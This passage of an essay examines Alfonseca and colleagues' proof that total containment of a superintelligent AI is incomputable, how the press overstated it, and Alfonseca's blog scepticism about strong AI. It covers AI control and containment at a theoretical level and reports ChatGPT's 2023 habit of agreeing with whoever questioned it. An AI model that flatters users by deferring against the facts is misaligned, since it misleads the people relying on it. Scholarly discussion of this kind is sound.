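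This dilemma does not depend on the halting problem. It is a persuasive reason to think that perfect control and perfect safety cannot be combined, and Yampolskiy argues that anything less is inadequate when human survival is at stake. His formal proof supports a weaker conclusion. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge in the survey that the proof covers only AI that takes orders literally, relies on self-referential paradoxes, and applies equally to control over humans and even to self-control.

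Haider sets a similarly high standard in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defining complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that such control is unattainable. But safety does not always require full predictability. Someone who cannot predict a chess program's next move may still know that the program can only move pieces.

### What the authors wrote and what the press reported

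Alfonseca and his colleagues narrowed their main claim between the 2016 preprint and the 2021 journal version. They added "total" to the abstract and changed the heading of the section containing the proof from "Containment is incomputable" to "Total Containment Is Incomputable". They also added the passage on approximate solutions and error rates. However, they strengthened one claim by changing the abstract's description of the simulations needed for strict containment from "infeasible" to "impossible". The title and Corollary 3 stayed the same, and neither includes the word "total".

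The publicity used broader language than the paper. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* opens with the claim that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI". IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, the version from Fernández Anta's institute, opens with the same sentence. Technology Decisions' *Can we control super-intelligent AI?* (2021), published two days after the press release, states that control "would not be possible". "Control" in this broad sense includes motivation selection, which the paper's containment problem leaves out.

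In the release, Manuel Cebrian says that machines already perform important tasks without their programmers fully understanding how they learned to do so. That is a reason to worry about real AI systems, but the proof does not use it, and Theorem 1 would hold even if programmers understood every machine they had built. Yuan's article was closer to the paper, reporting that "no single algorithm" could determine whether an AI would harm the world. According to CSER's response, many popular summaries presented the paper as proof that complex AI must have unintended consequences, which neither the theorem nor its corollary establishes.

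## Why Alfonseca doubts strong AI, and how that fits the paper

Alfonseca has explained his doubts about machine intelligence mainly on his blog, which he publishes in Spanish as *Divulciencia* and in English as *PopulScience*. He calls existing software "weak AI" and real intelligence in a machine "strong AI", which he says does not exist. In *Artificial neural networks* (2021), posted three months after a journal published the containment paper, he wrote that strong AI would compete with people in many fields and be self-aware. He thought it was far out of reach, "assuming it be possible, which I doubt".

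This definition combines ability with consciousness. Tests can measure how well a machine performs in many fields, but not whether it is aware of anything. Some of Alfonseca's arguments are about ability and others are about consciousness, so they need different replies.

### Failed predictions and common sense

In November 2017 Alfonseca argued on the blog that AI researchers had promised too much from the start. The group that gave the field its name in 1956 expected spectacular results within ten years. His main example was the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. By Alfonseca's account, Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that strong AI would come by 2000, then in 1999 changed the date to 2010, and between 2009 and 2014 changed it again to 2029. But Kurzweil had made a public bet in 2002 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, so the last date is older than Alfonseca says. Missed dates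 are a reason to distrust a forecaster, but they aren't evidence that strong AI is impossible.

Much of the 2017 post quotes Ramón López de Mántaras, then director of Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, whose position differs from Alfonseca's. López de Mántaras doubted the 2029 date and saw no scientific basis for predictions beyond 10 or 15 years. He also said that artificial intelligences would still differ from human ones in 100,000 or 200,000 years. He called a machine intelligence similar to the human kind impossible, but he did not say the same of a versatile one, and a machine that differs from people may still outperform them.

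Alfonseca's more specific objection was that machines lacked common sense, an obstacle that several experts had stressed at a debate in Barcelona that year. He gave examples of what people know and machines did not. Splitting a piece of chalk produces two pieces of chalk, but splitting a table does not produce two tables. A person has to be awake to eat, and nobody can remember the future. This objection is about what machines can do, and it is much weaker now because current language models routinely answer such questions correctly, although they still make some mistakes that people would not.

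He also cited a survey in which 352 AI experts, on average, expected machines to do all our tasks better than we do by 2140. Katja Grace and colleagues, who published the survey in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked about this in two ways. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers by about 2061, and even odds that every occupation could be fully automated by about 2138. Alfonseca's date matches the answer about occupations, but his wording fits the question about tasks. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the gap of more than 75 years suggests that the experts had no firm view. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023, the even-odds date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

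### Two sessions with ChatGPT

In January 2023 Alfonseca questioned ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, and he reported the results in February. The first session, in *A conversation with ChatGPT* (2023), was about general relativity and cosmology. He asked for Friedmann's equations, which describe the expansion of the universe, and ChatGPT gave him a version without the cosmological constant. When he mentioned the constant, ChatGPT apologised, added it, and said that it accelerates the expansion. He pointed out that the constant can be negative, and ChatGPT apologised again.

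ChatGPT also backed down when he objected that most of the "predictions" it credited to the standard cosmological model were adjustments to data that astronomers already had. He noted that it always agreed with him and that its answers became more accurate as he pointed out their faults. He concluded that the program made sense only for people already expert in the subject they were asking about.

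In the second session, which he described in *Another conversation with ChatGPT* (2023), he tried to get the program to contradict itself. He asked about tachyons, hypothetical particles that travel faster than light. In relativity, the Lorentz factor, 1/√(1 − v²/c²), gives how much time slows for an object moving at speed v, where c is the speed of light. If v is greater than c, the expression under the root is negative and the factor is an imaginary number. ChatGPT first answered that a tachyon's time dilation would be negative. When he corrected it, it accepted the imaginary factor but added that time would run backwards. It withdrew that claim too when he objected.

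He then asked whether quantum entanglement proves that information can travel instantaneously, expecting the answer to be no. ChatGPT answered that sending information this way was "not yet possible". He had to ask three more questions before it replied that, on present knowledge, this will never be possible.

Alfonseca called ChatGPT an excellent advance in language processing, but still only weak AI. He hoped that such tools would not replace search engines, because he wants to know where information comes from before he decides how much to trust it.

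The program did make errors, and its tendency to agree with the questioner is a serious fault in a source of information. But the sessions are evidence of what one program could do in January 2023, not of what later systems can do. They also do not bear on consciousness, since conscious people make mistakes about tachyons and defer to experts too.

### A text generator in 18 instructions

In June 2023 Alfonseca went further and built a text generator of his own, which he presented in *A model for ChatGPT* (2023). He trained it on one of his novels, *A Face in Time*, which has about 33,000 words, 6,211 of them different. It works as follows:

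1. During training, the program lists all the different words in the novel and records which word follows each short series of words, and how often.
2. When a user enters a query, the program searches its records for all or part of the query and finds the words that came next in the novel.
3. It chooses one of those words at random, giving more weight to the frequent ones.
4. It adds the chosen word to the end of the query and repeats the process.

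Suppose five words have followed a series 6, 4, 2, 1 and 1 times. The total is 14, so the program draws a number from 1 to 14. A number from 1 to 6 selects the first word, a number from 7 to 10 the second, and so on. The query program had only 18 instructions in APL. When Alfonseca entered "time travel", it continued with "is impossible!" on one attempt and "is one of their favorite topics" on another.

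Alfonseca writes that his program and ChatGPT are "almost the same" apart from the volume of training data, because a neural network is just another way of implementing an algorithm. He concludes that ChatGPT, like his program, has no consciousness.

He is right about the last step, since a language model also assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and usually picks one by a weighted draw. But Alfonseca's program looks up its probabilities in a table. With 6,211 words there are about 240 billion possible three-word series, and his novel contains at most 33,000 of them. For any other series, the program has to ignore part of the query. More text would help only a little, because the same vocabulary allows about 10^38 series of ten words. A neural network instead calculates the probabilities from the whole text it is given, and it can do this for text that nobody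 has written before.

Researchers have begun to trace these calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that the model forms an internal representation of Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced that representation with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A program that counts which words follow which has no such intermediate step to replace.

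*Towards a Non-Reactionary Humanistic Approach to AI* (2023) criticises sceptics who rely on weak arguments and outdated concepts, and Alfonseca's comparison is open to that criticism. His conclusion about consciousness may still be true, but it does not follow from the comparison, because the two programs work so differently. Better test scores would not refute his conclusion either. In *Transhumanismo y consciencia fenoménica* (2022), Garrido Merchán argues that no tool exists for measuring whether a system is conscious. Questions about thinking are easier to separate from consciousness. In *Pensamiento, creatividad y máquinas*, Blanco Pérez uses minimal definitions of thinking and creativity and finds no reason in principle why a strong AI could not think creatively.

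### Transhumanism and mind uploading

Alfonseca has similar doubts about transhumanism, the project of improving the human species through technology. In *Transhumanism, is it possible?* (2023), he complains that commentators on transhumanism ask whether humanity is ready for the coming changes without first asking whether those changes are feasible.

One of Alfonseca's arguments is against Kurzweil's prediction of a technological singularity, a point at which progress becomes practically unlimited. Alfonseca replies that growth which looks exponential always turns out to be logistic, meaning that it slows down and approaches a maximum. Kurzweil answers that a new technology can start another curve when the old one levels off. In a post on the limits of technology, Alfonseca (2021) compared two linked logistic curves with an exponential one. They look much the same up to 8.5 on the horizontal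 axis. At 10, the exponential curve has reached 3, while the logistic one is still below 1. At 30, the exponential curve is at about 1,446 million and the logistic one at about 2. He argues that the number of linked curves would have to tend to infinity to keep up with the exponential.

That is a good argument against unlimited growth, but strong AI only requires progress to continue until machines reach human ability. A logistic curve may pass that level before it flattens, because its shape does not determine how high its maximum is.

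Alfonseca also points to missed milestones. The Avatar 2045 project, which aims at "cybernetic immortality", planned to develop a life-support system that would keep a human brain working inside a robot between 2020 and 2025. In 2023 he saw no sign that this would happen, and the project had also not achieved its first stage, due by 2020. But a technology can be possible and still be very far away. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, quoted in *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019), writes that no laws of physics prevent the recreation of a person's mind in a computer, though the details may take centuries. According to an article on ZME Science, uploading is possible in theory, but researchers have barely begun to understand the brain.

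In December 2022 Alfonseca examined four proposed ways of becoming immortal: longer life expectancy, medical robots, artificial organs and downloading consciousness. *Will robots help us to be immortal?* (2022) is about tiny robots that would destroy every dangerous microbe and cancer cell in the body. He doubts that engineers could design something better than the immune system within 30 years, since it has been improving for 600 million years, but he accepts that they might do so in a few thousand. Evolution's pace is a poor guide to how long engineers would need, because people already help the immune system with vaccines and antibiotics that took far less time to develop. His stronger point is that defeating all diseases would not be enough, because the maximum human lifespan, which he puts at around 120 years, would still have to increase without limit.

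In *Will cyborgs be immortal?* (2022), Alfonseca accepts that people may one day replace many of their failing organs. But the brain ages too, and he holds that personal identity depends on it, so the person dies when the brain dies. The strongest reply is that the brain could also be replaced, a little at a time. In *Dualism through Reductionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagines an operation in which computer simulations replace one small clump of brain tissue after another. The patient stays conscious throughout, and by the end the mind is running on a machine. If the person survives each step, it is hard to say when the original person could have died.

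Uploading by a single scan is harder to defend, since the original person could still be alive beside the copy. Alfonseca raises a similar puzzle about the "immortal" jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii*, which can turn back into a polyp from which many new jellyfish grow. He asks which one is immortal. Diéguez (2022), in *El volcado de la mente en la máquina*, concludes that on most philosophical accounts of personal identity, uploading would amount to death. Mapping Ignorance's *Your mind will never be uploaded to a computer* also rejects uploading, but accepts that a perfect physical copy of a person would feel the same as the original. One can therefore doubt uploading without believing that the mind is more than matter.

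Alfonseca does reject materialism, however, and this plays a large role in his argument. He writes that predictions of strong AI, and of its fusion with humans, usually start from materialist monism, the view that only matter exists. If that view is false, as he believes, the predictions will "automatically fail". He even avoids the phrase "conscious machines" because of its materialistic connotations. *Digital Immortality* (2007) takes the opposite position, that there is no scientific reason a machine could not be conscious.

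His conclusion does not follow even if materialism is false. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects materialism but argues that a machine organised in the same way as a brain would be conscious. The argument is even weaker when applied to ability, because a machine could prove theorems, write software or plan an attack without being conscious.

### His view in 2026

Alfonseca's *Natural and artificial intelligence*, posted in January 2026, is mostly about ability. It draws on *Free Agents*, by the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell. Following Mitchell, Alfonseca writes that language models fail in kinds of situation that their training data did not cover, whereas people find these easy. He adds that animals need far less data and energy than language models do.

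His main argument is about causes. If event Y always follows event X, X may cause Y, or the two may only be correlated. An animal can find out which by acting on the world, for example by blocking X and seeing whether Y still happens. Alfonseca believes that current AI programs cannot do this and are therefore unprepared to behave even like intelligent animals. He thinks strong AI would require "a radical paradigm shift".

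Mitchell suggests that an artificial general intelligence may need a body, but he allows that it could be software acting in a simulated environment. AI systems already meet at least part of this condition. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became a world-class player of chess and Go by playing against itself, as Alfonseca explained in 2021. An AI agent that writes software can change one line, run the program and see whether the error has gone, which is the kind of test he describes. AlphaZero also coped with new situations, since games of chess and Go soon reach positions that it never met in training, although a board game is a much narrower setting than the ones Alfonseca has in mind. The energy comparison is fair, but a machine can be highly capable without being efficient.

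In the same post, Alfonseca says while discussing his own novels that he doubts strong AI can be achieved, "at least in the short term". This is milder than his doubt in 2021 about whether it was possible at all. In February 2026 he wrote that computing tools had taken on tasks that, until very recently, only humans could perform.

### Whether the doubts fit the paper

The simplest way to reconcile Alfonseca's doubts with the paper is to read its conclusion as a conditional claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence, no algorithm can guarantee its containment. A person can prove this and still doubt that anyone will build one. Alfonseca told Yuan that the theorem would be only a theoretical exercise if machines never reached human-level intelligence, which supports this reading.

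Two passages make his doubts harder to reconcile with the paper. The paper's warning that people may not notice the arrival of superintelligent machines sounds as if such machines are coming. And in *Transhumanism, is it possible?* Alfonseca writes that if advances are not feasible, the study of their consequences "becomes secondary". By that standard, his best-known paper is about a secondary question, which makes it an odd choice of subject but not a contradiction.

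Another possibility is that the theorem and Alfonseca's doubts both reflect a belief that computation has limits. In May and June 2021 he published consecutive posts on the limits of mathematics, physics, biology and technology. In March 2026 he posted a summary of his blog that Google's NotebookLM had generated and he had corrected by hand. The summary calls strong AI a myth and lists the halting problem among the obstacles, on the grounds that nobody can implement Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm humans.

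This may describe his outlook well, but it is a poor argument against strong AI. The theorem limits what a checker can determine about other programs, not how intelligent a program can become. A machine could outperform people in every field and still be unable to solve the halting problem. The paper's conclusion even assumes that a superintelligence could be a program, since the theorem applies only to programs.

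The six authors may also have disagreed about the future. Cebrian's comments in the press release make the problem sound much closer than Alfonseca's blog does. Signing a joint paper commits each author to its proof, but not to the others' expectations. Such a disagreement might explain the sentence about the arrival of superintelligent machines, though that is a guess. Alfonseca's answer to Yuan reconciles his own views without that guess.

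The conditional reading is therefore the most plausible, but it leaves unclear which kind of machine Alfonseca doubts. His definition of strong AI requires self-awareness, while the paper defines a superintelligent machine by what its program can run and what input it receives, and does not mention consciousness. A machine could surpass the best human minds in practically every field without being aware of anything. Alfonseca would presumably have to call such a machine weak AI, yet it would be the kind his paper is about.

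His case against conscious machines thus gives no reason to think that the superintelligence the paper supposes will never exist. The NotebookLM summary cites the philosopher John Searle's view that a machine can simulate feelings without having them. Even if Searle is right, a machine that only simulated planning could still carry out a harmful plan. Only Alfonseca's doubts about ability are reasons to think such a machine won't be built, and progress since 2021 has weakened those doubts most. This is an inference from his definitions, and he has not conceded it. But his answer to Yuan also makes the theorem's importance depend on how intelligent machines become, not on whether they are conscious.
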